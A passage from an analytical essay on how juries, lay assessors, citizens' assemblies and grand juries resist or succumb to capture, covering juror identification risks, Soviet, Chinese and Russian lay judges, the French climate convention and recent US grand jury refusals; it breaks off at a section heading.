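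In *The Effects of Juror Anonymity on Jury Verdicts*, D. Lance Hazelwood and John Brigham (1998) had groups of students judge a fictional disciplinary case against another student. When the evidence was strong, anonymous juries convicted roughly 70% of the time and identifiable ones roughly 40%. This large difference gives the defence lawyers' objection some support. But it appeared where a conviction was easiest to justify, so anonymity may have made some students more willing to reach an unpopular but correct verdict. The results don't establish which explanation is right, and a student panel has much less to fear than a jury in a gang trial.

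Anonymous juries sometimes acquit. Gotti's jury did, though one juror had taken a bribe, and so did the jury in the 2016 trial of seven people over the armed occupation of the Malheur wildlife refuge in Oregon. A few acquittals can't show that anonymity has no effect, because nobody knows how the same jurors would have voted if they had been named.

The internet has changed the argument for anonymity. *Socially Networked Jurors Raise Concern* (2011) supported anonymity because strangers could contact jurors through Facebook, and cited the trial of the former Illinois governor Rod Blagojevich, in which the judge withheld jurors' names from the media until after the verdict. Ressler (2024) argues that courts should consider harm to jurors' privacy as well as physical danger, in both civil and criminal cases. If courts followed that advice and used anonymity routinely, people could infer less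 from it about any particular defendant.

### Identifying jurors without their names

A court can hide a juror's name and still reveal enough to identify her. During jury selection for Trump's criminal trial in New York in April 2024, reporters couldn't publish names but did publish details from jurors' answers in court. One juror, a nurse, told the judge that friends, colleagues and relatives had figured out that she was on the jury. He excused her and told reporters to stop publishing where jurors worked.

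A few ordinary details can be enough to identify a juror. In a county with 500,000 adults, about half share her sex. If one in 12 fits her age group, one in 20 lives in her town and one in 500 has her job, a rough calculation leaves only about two people who fit all four details (500,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 12 ÷ 20 ÷ 500). Real details are correlated, so the number could be higher or lower, but anyone who knew the juror would recognise her from them.

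Until recently, a stranger needed a lot of time or skill to make the same connection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2026) used large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, to link anonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people. The system extracted identifying details from ordinary text, searched for similar profiles, and compared the best candidates to rule out false matches. At best, it found 68% of the matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without language models found almost none at the same accuracy.

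These tests don't directly measure the risk to jurors. Many of the people in them had written a great deal online, whereas a juror may give only a few short answers in court. But the searcher already knows roughly where a juror lives and can watch her walk into the building. A false match is dangerous too, because someone unconnected to the trial may receive the threats. If nine in ten matches were correct, a search that named someone for each of 12 jurors would name about one wrong person on average.

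Courts can reduce the risk of jurors being identified by asking about jobs and neighbourhoods in sealed questionnaires instead of in public, and by giving reporters only general descriptions of jurors. These measures make it somewhat harder for the public to judge whether the lawyers chose the jury fairly, and they can't hide jurors' faces from people in the courtroom. If identifying someone now takes an afternoon instead of a week, the time between the draw and the verdict has to be shorter to give the same protection, but few complex trials can go any faster.

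### Judges have guards, but for longer

Judges can't be anonymous, and they receive many threats. The US Marshals Service, which protects federal courts, counted 564 threats against federal judges in the year to September 2025, up from 509 the year before. That is about one threat for every five of the roughly 2,700 judges it protects, although some judges receive several and most receive none. The count includes only threats the Marshals learned about.

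Elected officials also report threats. In a Brennan Center survey published in 2024, 43% of state legislators said they had been threatened in the previous three years, and 18% of local officeholders said they had been threatened in the previous year and a half. Surveys and official counts measure different things, so these percentages can't show whether legislators are in more danger than judges. Good figures for jurors are harder to find, partly because responsibility for jurors is spread across thousands of courts.

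A judge who serves for 20 years is a known target for about 200 times as long as a juror in a five-week trial like Clancy's. A faction can also gain more by frightening a judge, who will decide many other cases. But a judge has training, court security and someone to call about a suspicious letter. After a gunman killed federal judge Esther Salas's son at their home in 2020, Congress passed a law that helps federal judges, but not jurors, remove their addresses and other personal information from the internet.

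Jurors usually go home each night without guards, and the court's protection often ends with the verdict, when public attention may be greatest. Sequestration can protect them during a trial, but it separates them from their families and makes people less willing to serve. Extending the judges' privacy law to jurors for a year or two after a dangerous trial would help modestly. It would work best if the removal of jurors' addresses began before the court named them, because removal can't erase copies that strangers have already made.

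## Lay judges in Soviet, Chinese and Russian courts

A faction that controls the judge may not need to bribe or threaten the citizens on the panel. Lay assessors like the ones in Turin often have enough votes to overrule the professional judges they sit with. Soviet and Chinese assessors have had that power in millions of cases but have hardly ever used it. Russia's juries, which vote without a judge in the room, acquit far more often than its judges do.

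### Soviet people's assessors

An ordinary Soviet trial court had one professional judge and two people's assessors. All three had equal votes on guilt, sentence and points of law, so the assessors could acquit a defendant the judge wanted to convict. Workplace and neighbourhood meetings elected the assessors by open vote rather than choosing them by lottery, and each assessor served for a couple of weeks a year. The main exception came in early 1918, just after the revolution. Courts then often picked assessors at random, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, and skilled lawyers from the old bar could sway some of them.

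Russians called the later assessors "nodders". Stephen Thaman, a scholar of Russian juries, wrote that they depended completely on the judge, who depended in turn on instructions from the party or other local officials. A party that controlled the judge therefore usually got the assessors' votes as well. Pastukhov, who studied how Soviet citizens elected and recalled judges, found that party and administrative bodies influenced both the early stages and the results of this process.

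Observers agree that assessors almost never outvoted the judge, but deliberations were secret, so a reliable count is hard to come by.

### China's regulars

China took the idea of people's assessors partly from Soviet law. Under rules from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2004), part of China's legislature, candidates applied or an organisation recommended them, and the president of the local court nominated them for five-year terms.

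The legal scholar He Xin spent a month in 2012 at a district court in Shaanxi province, where he interviewed 11 assessors and eight judges. He also telephoned judges in other regions. He reports in *Double Whammy* (2016) that the court had 42 assessors, who sat in 713 of its 775 ordinary-procedure cases in 2011. The busiest assessor attended 139 cases and the least busy attended four. The rules required assessors to be chosen at random for each case, but court staff phoned people who were available and easy to work with. Many were pensioners or unemployed people who found the fee of 35 yuan for about two hours worthwhile.

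The assessors usually knew nothing about a case until the hearing began, and they seldom asked questions. There was usually no deliberation afterwards, but a clerk still wrote minutes of one, typically recording that the assessor "agreed". The assessor signed them, sometimes after the judge had announced the decision. One assessor who had sat in more than 250 cases could remember two in which a judge had taken his advice.

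He Xin heard of only three cases in which an assessor had challenged a judge. In one, a woman had sold a colleague her right to buy a subsidised flat and wanted to cancel the sale after prices tripled. One assessor was a friend of the buyer. She and another assessor complained to the judge's superior, who ordered a real deliberation, and they outvoted the judge. Days later the judge offered the second assessor a cigarette, explained that "the court leader" disagreed, and got his signature. The assessors learned from the parties that the judge's view had prevailed. The judge may have been right to suspect the buyer's friend, but the court could lawfully have replaced her for bias before the vote.

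### The 2018 law

China's legislature tried to fix much of this in the *People's Assessors Law* (2018). Justice officials, the court and the police now randomly draw at least five times as many names as they need from the list of permanent residents. They check who is eligible and willing to serve, then draw the assessors from that group. Assessors must be at least 28 and should normally have finished high school. They serve for five years, generally without a second term, and a further draw decides who sits in each case. Up to a fifth of the places can still go to people who apply or whom an organisation recommends.

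On a three-member panel, assessors vote on everything. A seven-member panel has three judges and four assessors, and courts are supposed to use it for public-interest lawsuits and serious crimes with a major social impact, among other cases. On these larger panels, assessors may comment on the law but vote only on the facts. They could help decide whether an official took money, but not whether taking it was a crime. The panel separates factual questions from legal ones, and China Justice Observer's *In China, What Can People's Assessors Do?* (2021) explains that questions that are hard to classify count as factual, which somewhat favors the assessors. Citizens therefore have a majority of the votes in the most important cases only when the panel decides the facts.

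The random draw also leaves officials a lot of room to shape the pool. Miao's *"Democratizing" Courts in an Authoritarian Polity?* (2021) covers three courts that were trying out the reform in 2017, before the law passed. In one city the police filtered 5.7 million residents by age and criminal record and drew 3,000, whom officials then screened down to a pool of 300. Court administrators said they looked at candidates' work, their reputation and whether they had ever petitioned against the authorities. Another of the courts hadn't used a random draw. Of the 98 assessors Miao surveyed, 55% belonged to the Communist Party, compared with about 6% of the population.

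A skewed pool does even more damage when officials also control the judges. Suppose that on a seven-member panel, all three judges and every assessor who is a party member vote as the party wants, while the other assessors vote against it. Real party members are less obedient than this. The party then needs only one of the four assessors for a majority. If 55% of the pool are party members, it will get at least one in 96% of draws (1 − 0.45⁴). If the pool matched the population, the figure would be about 23%.

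### What changed afterwards

By the end of 2024 China had more than 341,000 people's assessors, who had taken part in over 14 million cases since the law took effect (Cao 2025, *China has over 341,000 people's assessors*). Few of those cases seem to have been major trials heard by seven-member panels, on which citizens hold a majority. Zhang (2025), in *人民陪審員實質性參審的理論闡釋與實踐路徑*, an article on assessors' real participation in trials, surveyed 2,343 assessors in one province. About 70% had never sat on a seven-member panel, and another 27% had done so only occasionally. Yu (2023), in *Research on the Application Scope of the Seven Member Collegial Panel*, found that criminal courts very rarely used these panels in the law's first three years, and that the court itself nearly always made the decision to use one.

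The old habits also continued. In another of Zhang's questionnaires, many assessors said they had never or hardly ever had a chance to serve, and some complained that judges barely asked for their opinion and wanted only a signature. In Miao's earlier survey, about 60% of assessors had stayed silent throughout the trial and the deliberation, and 32% had signed minutes of deliberations they had taken no part in.

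One county court did better. It drew assessors afresh for each case, limited each to 20 cases a year and invited them to read the files beforehand. Over 18 months they sat in 194 cases, up from 98 in an earlier period of the same length, and the number of appeals in those cases fell from 20 to 18. Zhang, who worked with the court under a research contract, takes this as a sign that the assessors had real influence. They did attend more often, but people can have many reasons not to appeal. The county's party committee for legal affairs had also told employers to consider court service in staff appraisals, which probably improved attendance but gave the authorities another way to put pressure on the assessors.

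The best evidence that assessors influence judgments comes from *An Empirical Research on the Performance of People's Assessors in Adjudication* (Wang and Yu, 2023), which analysed about 360,000 criminal judgments and found more lenient outcomes when assessors took part. One of the two cases in which He Xin's veteran assessor had influenced a judge fits this pattern. The assessor recommended a suspended sentence for a taxi driver with a baby, and the judge agreed.

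But a judge's willingness to grant mercy doesn't show that assessors can make a judge accept a refusal. In that case, sending the mother to prison would also have left the court with the problem of who would look after the child. Wang and Yu describe judges as forming strategic alliances with assessors. Courts also choose many of the cases that assessors hear. *Caught between Professionalism and Populism* (Yu and Wang, 2022), an earlier study of 23 million decisions from 2014 to 2016, found that courts tended to use assessors in routine cases without political significance. Assessors may therefore soften thousands of ordinary sentences without ever obstructing the party.

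### How the judge gets the assessors' votes

The judge has usually read the file, while the assessor is hearing the case for the first time. The judge also runs the hearing, does most of the questioning, explains the law and is responsible for the written judgment. In one Sichuan court, judges often asked one assessor to speak first in the deliberation, but if that assessor disagreed with the judge, the judge would quickly answer before the other assessor had given an opinion.

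An assessor who still objects may lose the work. One told He Xin that corruption was a real reason for shutting assessors out of deliberations. When asked why he hadn't reported a case to the court president, he answered, "I still want to keep this appointment for a few more years!" A judge told Miao, "If an assessor repeatedly refuses to cooperate, we will not use him again." Judges who need reappointment face the same pressure, but for assessors it can start again with every case. The 2018 law made second terms rare and required a draw for each case, but it left the local court and justice officials in charge of assessors' training, appraisals and rewards.

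Professionals also dominate mixed panels in countries where no party controls the courts. In the German studies that He Xin reviews, lay judges rarely asked questions, and when they disagreed with the professionals, it was mostly the lay judges who changed their votes. Some of this deference is sensible, since a judge often knows better. But if citizens nearly always defer, a mixed panel is only about as hard to capture as its judge.

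Chinese judges have superiors to satisfy. In one case, a township government had broken a lease because it preferred another tenant, and its head had spoken to the court president about the dispute. Two assessors insisted that the government was at fault. They were inconvenient partly because nobody had told them what the government wanted. The judge told He Xin that there was no point in deliberating with people who understood neither contract law nor the "complicated political factors".

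A panel's decision may not be final even when the judge sides with the assessors, because each court has an adjudication committee that can settle a case its members didn't hear. He Xin found in *Black Hole of Responsibility* (2012) that one such committee changed a relatively high share of the opinions judges proposed in the criminal cases it reviewed. Under the 2018 law, a serious disagreement on a panel can go to the court president, who decides whether to send it to the committee. The head of a court division can also choose which panel gets a case (Pißler, *Lay Judges in China under the New People's Assessors Law*, 2020), so randomly drawn assessors may sit with a hand-picked judge. More recent interviews suggest that judges now face less influence of the kind the party considers improper, but that the kind it considers legitimate has persisted or grown (He Xin, *Pressures on Chinese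 Judges under Xi*).

Assessors may be bolder when more of them sit together. Gao (2024), in *合议庭结构对陪审员实质参审刑事案件的影响*, a study of how panel make-up affects assessors, analysed more than 1,700 questionnaires and found that they participated more substantively on larger panels with a higher share of citizens. But four assessors can outvote three judges only if all four vote together against them. If each assessor has an independent 20% chance of giving way (an invented figure), there is a 59% chance that at least one will.

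### Russian juries

Russia reintroduced juries in 1993 and later abolished people's assessors. Since June 2018, defendants facing certain serious charges have been able to ask for a jury in district courts as well as in the higher regional courts. District juries have six members and regional juries have eight, all drawn at random. Jurors hear the evidence in front of a judge but deliberate and vote without the judge. A conviction needs a majority, so three of the six jurors in a district court are enough to acquit.

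The table uses 2022 figures from Re: Russia, a website that publishes analysis of Russian politics. The last column is a rough estimate of how many defendants kept their acquittals. Higher courts overturned 61% of jury acquittals and 35% of other acquittals, and the estimate assumes that these shares were the same in district and regional cases.

| Court | Who decided guilt | Acquitted | Acquitted after appeals |
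|---|---|---|---|
| District | Jury | 32% | 12% |
| District | Judges | 0.21% | 0.14% |
| Regional | Jury | 14% | 5% |
| Regional | Judges | 0.66% | 0.43% |

In district courts, juries therefore acquitted about 150 times as often as judges, and in regional courts about 21 times as often. Newer figures are scarce. A lawyer quoted by UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, later put the jury acquittal rate at 20 to 25%. Russia took its court statistics offline in April 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Removes 2 Decades of Court Statistics From Public Access* (2026).

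Some of the gap in acquittal rates must come from differences between the cases. Defendants have to ask for a jury, and someone with a strong defence has more reason to ask. Many of those tried by a judge alone have already admitted the crime, so an acquittal is unlikely.

But these differences would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap in acquittal rates. Suppose that only one in ten defendants in the judge-only district cases seriously contested the charge, and that every acquittal came from this group. Judges would then have acquitted 2.1% of the group, a fifteenth of the jury rate. They would have matched the jury rate of 32% only if one defendant in 150 had seriously contested the charge. The type of crime doesn't explain the gap either. The charge with the highest acquittal rate in Re: Russia's list, a serious form of abuse of power by officials, reached only 3.72%. Comparing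 similar contested cases would give a better estimate of the effect, which would probably be smaller than 150 times but still large.

A higher acquittal rate suggests that prosecutors can't count on juries the way they can count on judges, though it doesn't prove that juries decide more accurately.

### How Russian officials get around juries

Russian officials have responded to juries mostly by limiting the effect of their verdicts. Higher courts overturned 54% of jury acquittals in 2019, 62% in 2020, 71% in 2021 and 61% in 2022. They usually cite formal violations, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Guilty-oriented justice* (2023), which puts the share overturned in Spain at no more than 10%. Prosecutors can then retry the case before a new jury. In 2003 a jury acquitted Valentin Danilov, a physicist accused of spying for China. The Supreme Court overturned the acquittal, a second jury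 convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years.

At the end of 2008, Russia passed a law ending jury trials for treason, espionage, terrorism, sabotage, organising mass riots and some other crimes. Prosecutors can also choose a lesser charge that doesn't carry the right to a jury. Juries now hear just over a thousand cases a year, less than 0.1% of the total.

Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that judges impose much heavier sentences after a jury convicts than when they sit alone. Part of the difference may come from the lighter sentences usually given to people who confess, but the difference still discourages defendants from asking for a jury.

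### What a random panel needs

He Xin argues that assessors in China are weak both because they sit with professional judges and because the state is authoritarian. Russia's experience suggests that sitting with professionals matters a great deal on its own, since Russian juries acquit under a government that also keeps its judges under tight control. The comparison is imperfect because Russian jurors serve for a single case, while Chinese assessors serve for years, and the two countries differ in many other ways. But China has now added a lottery to a mixed court, and so far the lottery has changed much less than the text of the law would suggest.

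A random panel should therefore deliberate and vote without the officials it is meant to check. It will still need legal advice, which a judge can give in open court, where both sides can hear it and object. If a country insists on a mixed panel, the citizens could at least cast a secret vote before the judges say what they think.

The panel's refusal must also be binding. It is reasonable to allow an appeal when someone has bribed a juror, but a court that can cancel most refusals over formalities has taken back much of the power to approve.

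Members should serve only once, or a body independent of the officials they check should decide whether they are called again, what they are paid and how they are appraised. A ban on second terms does little if the judge can stop calling an awkward assessor.

Whoever supplies a panel's information, such as the prosecutor before a grand jury or the organisers of a citizens' assembly, can mislead it despite all these protections. The law also has to fix in advance which decisions need the panel's approval. Danilov's first jury was independent enough to acquit him of spying, but within five years the government had stopped juries from hearing such cases.

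## Who steers a citizens' assembly

Other people control most of what the members of a citizens' assembly see and do, even though no professional judges vote beside the members. A government usually commissions the assembly and sets its question. Organisers recruit the members, choose the experts and write the briefing. Facilitators lead the small-group discussions, and advisers often help to draft the proposals. After the members have voted and gone home, the government decides what to do with their report. A faction that influences any of these people may not need to approach the members.

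The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is unusually well documented because 30 researchers followed it. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in April 2019, after months of protests by the Yellow Vests, set off partly by a planned rise in the carbon tax. The convention had 150 members, cost €6.7 million and met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, concluded that the organisers strongly framed the discussion but the members still made their own choices.

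### Setting the question

The prime minister asked the convention how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He also picked two people from think tanks to chair the governance committee that ran the convention, and they appointed most of the committee's other members. The committee divided the subject into housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. These themes mostly concern how people use energy, so the convention had little to say about how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power, even though nobody had banned the topic.

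The committee also chose the recruitment quotas, which did not cover attitudes to climate change. Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020) report in *Citizen's Climate Convention* that 45% of members gave environmental protection the highest possible importance, compared with 25% of the public. Britain's climate assembly avoided this problem by including attitudes to climate change in its quotas.

Three guarantors supervised the committee and heard members' complaints. The presidents of the two chambers of parliament each appointed one, and the president of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, the advisory body that hosted the convention, appointed the third. Two convention members also sat on the committee, with a new pair drawn by lot between sessions.

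The members could change the agenda, as they did with the carbon tax. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising it. When economists came to discuss the tax in the second session, a few members angrily interrupted, saying it wasn't their job to make up for the government's failures. The organisers dropped the subject, and by the last session 57% of those voting wanted to wait five years before discussing an increase. This is good evidence that the organisers couldn't dictate the result. But it also suggests that a few determined members can shut down a subject that many others are willing to consider, so a faction might need only a handful of members to do the same.

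A government can also weaken an assembly through timing. Smith points out in *Ensuring citizens' assemblies land* that the question put to an assembly doesn't always relate to a decision the authority is about to make. If ministers have already settled their policy, even good recommendations may arrive too late.

The permanent Citizens' Council in German-speaking Belgium, which sets the agenda for new panels, takes much of this control away from the government. Its 24 members, drawn by lot from former panel members, can accept or refuse topics that politicians suggest. The safeguard is promising, but the region has only about 80,000 people and limited powers, so lobbies have less reason to interfere there than in France.

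### Choosing the experts

The French members requested some of the nearly 130 speakers they heard, and the committee requested the others. Pech and Pisani-Ferry, who helped organise the convention, describe several protections against one-sided advice. Volunteer academics checked factual claims when members asked, and 23 hearings presented two or three contrasting views of the same issue.

Observers were less impressed than the organisers. Giraudet and colleagues found that the organisers didn't always explain why they had invited someone, and ignored several requests for particular speakers. Experts typically spoke in turn, without a chance to challenge each other's evidence. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, reports that an official from the ecology ministry got 50 minutes in front of the whole convention, while a speaker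 from a think tank that wanted the economy to shrink got five. The organisers were assessing their own work, so the observers' criticisms probably deserve more weight.

In a survey at the last session, 92% of the 65 members who responded named outside experts among the most important sources of their opinions. This doesn't show that the experts misled anyone, since people who know little about a subject should learn from those who know more. To find out how much the choice of experts matters, researchers have to vary which experts the members hear.

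In March 2021, researchers in Finland varied the order in which members of a 70-person online panel on Covid restrictions heard from experts. Half the members questioned two health experts on the first day and a lawyer and a social scientist on the second. The other half heard them in the opposite order. After the first day, those who had heard the health experts became more supportive of binding rules over recommendations, but this shift disappeared after they heard the other pair. The order had no clear lasting effect on members' views.

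That is reassuring about an assembly that hears both sides, but not about one where a faction shuts the other side out. The Finnish members also wrote their own questions, and the organisers had no stake in the answers. With only 35 people in each half, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

An analysis of more than 380,000 words recorded at Ireland's 2016–2018 assembly similarly found that the experts' topics shaped the later discussions without dominating them. But it measured what members talked about, so it could have missed experts' influence on their opinions. Barrett, Gal and colleagues note that there is still little research on how the choice of experts, or the way organisers assign members to groups, affects an assembly's results.

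### Leading the small groups

The evidence on facilitators is more worrying. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) let 107 students in a political science class choose some of their course requirements. The students, who didn't know they were in an experiment, discussed the options in groups of about five and then took a binding vote. Some groups had a neutral moderator, while in others the moderator argued for one option.

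In one vote, only 17% of students with neutral moderators chose to write a long final paper instead of several short ones. Support for the long paper was about 20 percentage points higher when the moderator argued for it. In a second vote, on exams, support for the more popular option fell by a similar amount when moderators argued for the alternative.

A shift of 20 points across a whole assembly would overturn almost any majority smaller than 70 to 30. If only one group in five had a biased facilitator, the overall shift would be about four points, which would matter only in a close vote. Real assemblies last longer and hear from more people, so their members may be harder to sway than these students. But they may trust a professional facilitator more than students trust a moderator. The experiment combined an endorsement with an argument, so it can't show which had the effect.

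Some evidence comes from outside the classroom. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, one of the researchers watched moderators of the city's budget council interrupt, shout at and threaten participants. In a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, Macartan Humphreys and colleagues found that differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions. Both processes depended on the same kind of small-group discussion as a citizens' assembly, though neither was one.

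Removing facilitators doesn't solve the problem. At the French convention, Courant saw tables without facilitators where the most talkative members took over and others played with their phones. A better safeguard would be to assign facilitators to groups at random, move them around and compare the results. If one facilitator's groups keep reaching the same unusual conclusion, the organisers can look into it before the final vote.

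### Drafting and voting

Macron had promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", so the members had to produce something close to finished laws. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the members' ideas, technical advisers assessed them and six lawyers turned them into legal language. The members could reject a legal text that didn't match their intention, and the final report printed the legal text beside the members' own wording. Giraudet and colleagues still saw advisers push for some measures and discard others. Facilitators didn't always step in to defend the members' view.

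The voting rules made it harder for members to reject individual measures. Members voted on 150 measures in 44 blocks of up to 13, so anyone who disliked one measure had to accept it or reject its whole block. The organisers explained the rules only a few hours before the vote. Each member had helped to write only about a fifth of the measures, and estimates of how much each measure would cut emissions had arrived just days earlier. Members approved every block except one, a single proposal to cut the working week from 35 to 28 hours, leaving 149 proposals. Most blocks got at least 85% approval.

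Voting by block inflated these high figures, so they overstate how much the members agreed. Separate votes would have taken longer but shown more clearly which ideas the members wanted.

The members did resist the organisers on one important choice. Prominent members of the governance committee encouraged them to ask for referendums, but majorities of 60 to 80% refused to send their technical measures to one. Some thought the public would be less informed than they were, or would use the vote to punish Macron. Others didn't want to campaign. But the refusal also left ministers and parliament to decide on most of their proposals.

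### What happened to the 149 proposals

A week after the final session, Macron rejected three proposals: a 4% tax on company dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the constitution's preamble. He said he would support the other 146. By early 2021 the government counted 75 proposals as carried out and 71 as under way, according to Modern Ghana. The German broadcaster DW reported that the main climate bill contained fewer than half of the proposals.

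Independent counts were much less favourable. Courant's June 2021 count covered the bill and the government's direct measures. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) looked back several years later in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*.

| Who counted | Carried out as proposed | Changed, or still under way | Rejected or not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, early 2021 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
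| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Some of the difference comes from timing, since a proposal that looked dead in 2021 could have become law later. But much of it depends on what counts as carrying out a proposal. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, and the ban covered only three routes. A minister can call that a success even though a member may see it as a defeat. *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens' Assemblies* describes a similar problem in Gdańsk, where Poland's first assemblies seemed to have a large effect until a researcher looked more closely.

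Averchenkova and colleagues' count suggests that the convention had more influence than critics thought in 2021, and it also put some new ideas on the political agenda. But they found that the French government preferred incentives to regulation and was more responsive to detailed proposals. A company that feared regulation could gain more from lobbying ministers after the convention than from swaying its members, and Courant writes that many proposals disappeared or became weaker in negotiations that included lobbyists.

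When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. About 20 of them gave zeros on almost everything, apparently as a protest, which pulled the average down, but the median was also low, at 3. They rated the value of citizens' assemblies in general at 7.6.

This kind of selection is easier to see when the reasons for it are published. In a later consultation, the CESE, the council that hosted the convention, published a grid showing which of the citizens' proposals it had kept only partly or left out, with an explanation for each. A narrower question also helps, because it gives a government fewer proposals to choose from. A French assembly on school hours adopted just 20 recommendations in November 2025 (*French citizens' assembly calls for school reforms*).

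### Ireland's assembly on abortion

Ireland promised the members of its assembly less than Macron had promised his, but on abortion the assembly led to a much clearer result. The government appointed Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, to chair the assembly's 99 citizens. Parliament asked them what to do about the Eighth Amendment, a 1983 addition to the constitution that gave a fetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman. A steering group, which included members elected by the assembly, approved the speakers. Pech and Pisani-Ferry point out that the chair also helped write the proposals, which gave one government appointee a lot of influence over the wording.

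In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted said abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy. The government had promised only to respond to each recommendation and, if it accepted one, to set a date for a referendum. A parliamentary committee then studied the report, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to repeal the amendment.

The two votes asked different questions, but their similar results are a good sign. If the chair or the experts had pushed the members far from what an informed public would accept, the referendum would probably have shown it. We can't tell how much the assembly changed the outcome, because public opinion had been moving towards reform for years. The assembly may mostly have shown nervous politicians that a referendum was safe.

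In early 2018 the organisers of the Irish assembly learned that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random. The seven had joined after the abortion votes, so they didn't affect that result, but a faction could have used the same weakness to place its supporters.

Part of the difference between the two countries comes from the question each assembly was asked. Voters can decide whether to repeal one clause of a constitution, but ministers have many opportunities to delay or amend 149 climate proposals. A government could carry out 140 minor proposals, drop the nine important ones and still report that it had accepted 94% of them.

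### How an assembly differs from a jury

A trial jury leaves much less room for this kind of steering. The law fixes the question the jury must answer, and the answer is usually guilty or not guilty, so nobody can soften the verdict by redrafting it. The two sides choose their own witnesses and cross-examine each other's, as the advocates would before Bagg's oversight juries.

Courts also shield jurors from outsiders. French convention members could talk to the press, and the organisers encouraged them to meet businesses, unions and politicians between sessions. A court would normally remove a juror who discussed the case with an interested company. An assembly has good reason to be more open, since its members need to know how a policy would work in practice, but this openness gives lobbies easy access to them. From the sixth session, the committee kept the drafting confidential to limit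 outside pressure. The law also defines a juror's position much more clearly than an assembly member's. France was still trying to create a legal status for assembly members in its open-government plan for 2023 to 2025, an effort the Open Government Partnership's *IRM Action Plan Review* (2025) called promising.

The biggest difference between a jury and a citizens' assembly is that a jury can stop a conviction, while almost no assembly has been able to stop anything. A few have come close. In 2004 the government of British Columbia promised to put its assembly's proposal for a new voting system directly to a referendum. It did, but it required 60% support, and the proposal failed with 57.7%. In Gdańsk the mayor promised to carry out any recommendation that at least 80% of members supported. This political promise gave the assembly no legal power, and it didn't require the city to get the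 assembly's permission before acting.

The record of citizens' assemblies shows that ordinary people can handle a difficult subject, given time and help, and that organisers can influence them without fully controlling them. It is weak evidence about whether assemblies can resist a determined faction because, much as Umbers argued, outsiders gain little by swaying members whose votes a minister can ignore.

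That could change quickly if assemblies gained sign-off power. In a survey in late 2020, 63% of French respondents supported a permanent assembly of 150 randomly chosen citizens that could veto laws passed by parliament, although only 28% were confident that such people could deliberate productively on complex issues. In Hennig and colleagues' debate on sortition, Bagg warns that powerful interests would find ways to influence randomly chosen citizens who held ultimate power, perhaps more easily than they influence politicians, because those citizens have weaker ties to broader social groups. Companies that now wait for the ministers' response would have good reason to care who picks the experts.

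## American grand juries that refused to indict, 2025–2026

American grand jurors have the veto that citizens' assemblies lack, but for decades they hardly ever used it. Since 2025 they have refused to indict protesters, six members of Congress and a witness against President Trump. These refusals are useful evidence on capture because the same government that badly wanted the indictments also presented the evidence to the jurors.

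### What happens in the room

Most of the procedure favours the prosecutor, who needs only 12 of the 16 to 23 jurors to find probable cause. While the jurors hear evidence, the U.S. Code allows only government lawyers, the current witness, interpreters and someone to record the session in the room with them. *The Grand Jury Strikes Back* (Zelinsky and Reiser, 2025) points out that prosecutors can rely on hearsay that a trial court would exclude. Prosecutors don't have to mention evidence that helps the suspect, and they advise the jurors on the law and write the indictment. The government normally keeps the transcript.

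If a grand jury refuses to indict, the Justice Department's manual requires prosecutors to get the local US attorney's approval before trying again with the same grand jury or a different one. The manual also instructs prosecutors to bring a case only if the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict at trial. Prosecutors who follow that instruction should almost never fail to get an indictment.

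### How rare refusals used to be

In 2016, the last year for which the department published the figure, grand juries refused to indict in six of more than 150,000 criminal matters, according to Just Security. That is about one in 26,000, but most of those matters never reached a grand jury. *Federal Justice Statistics, 2016* (Motivans, 2020) reports that, of the 155,615 suspects whose matters ended that year, prosecutors declined to charge 16%, and magistrate judges, who deal with minor offences, handled another 37%. The government prosecuted the remaining 72,000 or so in the main federal courts, and some of them will have waived their right to a grand jury. The rate of refusal among cases put to a grand jury was therefore probably somewhat above one in 12,000.

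Zelinsky and Reiser report 11 refusals out of 162,000 for 2010. The highest annual count in the last decade of published data was 23 refusals in 2007, when there were 68,413 new criminal cases, or about one refusal per 3,000 cases (Bloomberg Law, *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

By July 2026 Just Security had counted at least 18 publicly known refusals since Trump returned to office. Two more came to light that autumn, making at least 20. A refusal rate can't be calculated from this count, because nobody outside the government knows how many cases prosecutors presented. The count also misses any refusal that stayed secret, and it includes only two from Los Angeles, where prosecutors reportedly got seven indictments from at least 38 felony cases over the June 2025 protests and grand juries refused repeatedly. Courts and prosecutors report refusals, known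 as "no bills", inconsistently, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Case Tracker*.

The known total of refusals for those 18 months is lower than the official total for 2007 alone. The two numbers come from such different sources that comparing them can't establish a national increase. There is much better evidence of an increase in Washington, where the federal court received just over 5,000 indictments between 2005 and October 2025. Even at the 2007 rate, we would expect fewer than two refusals there in those 20 years. Grand jurors refused in at least eight cases within about two months in 2025.

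### Washington's street arrests

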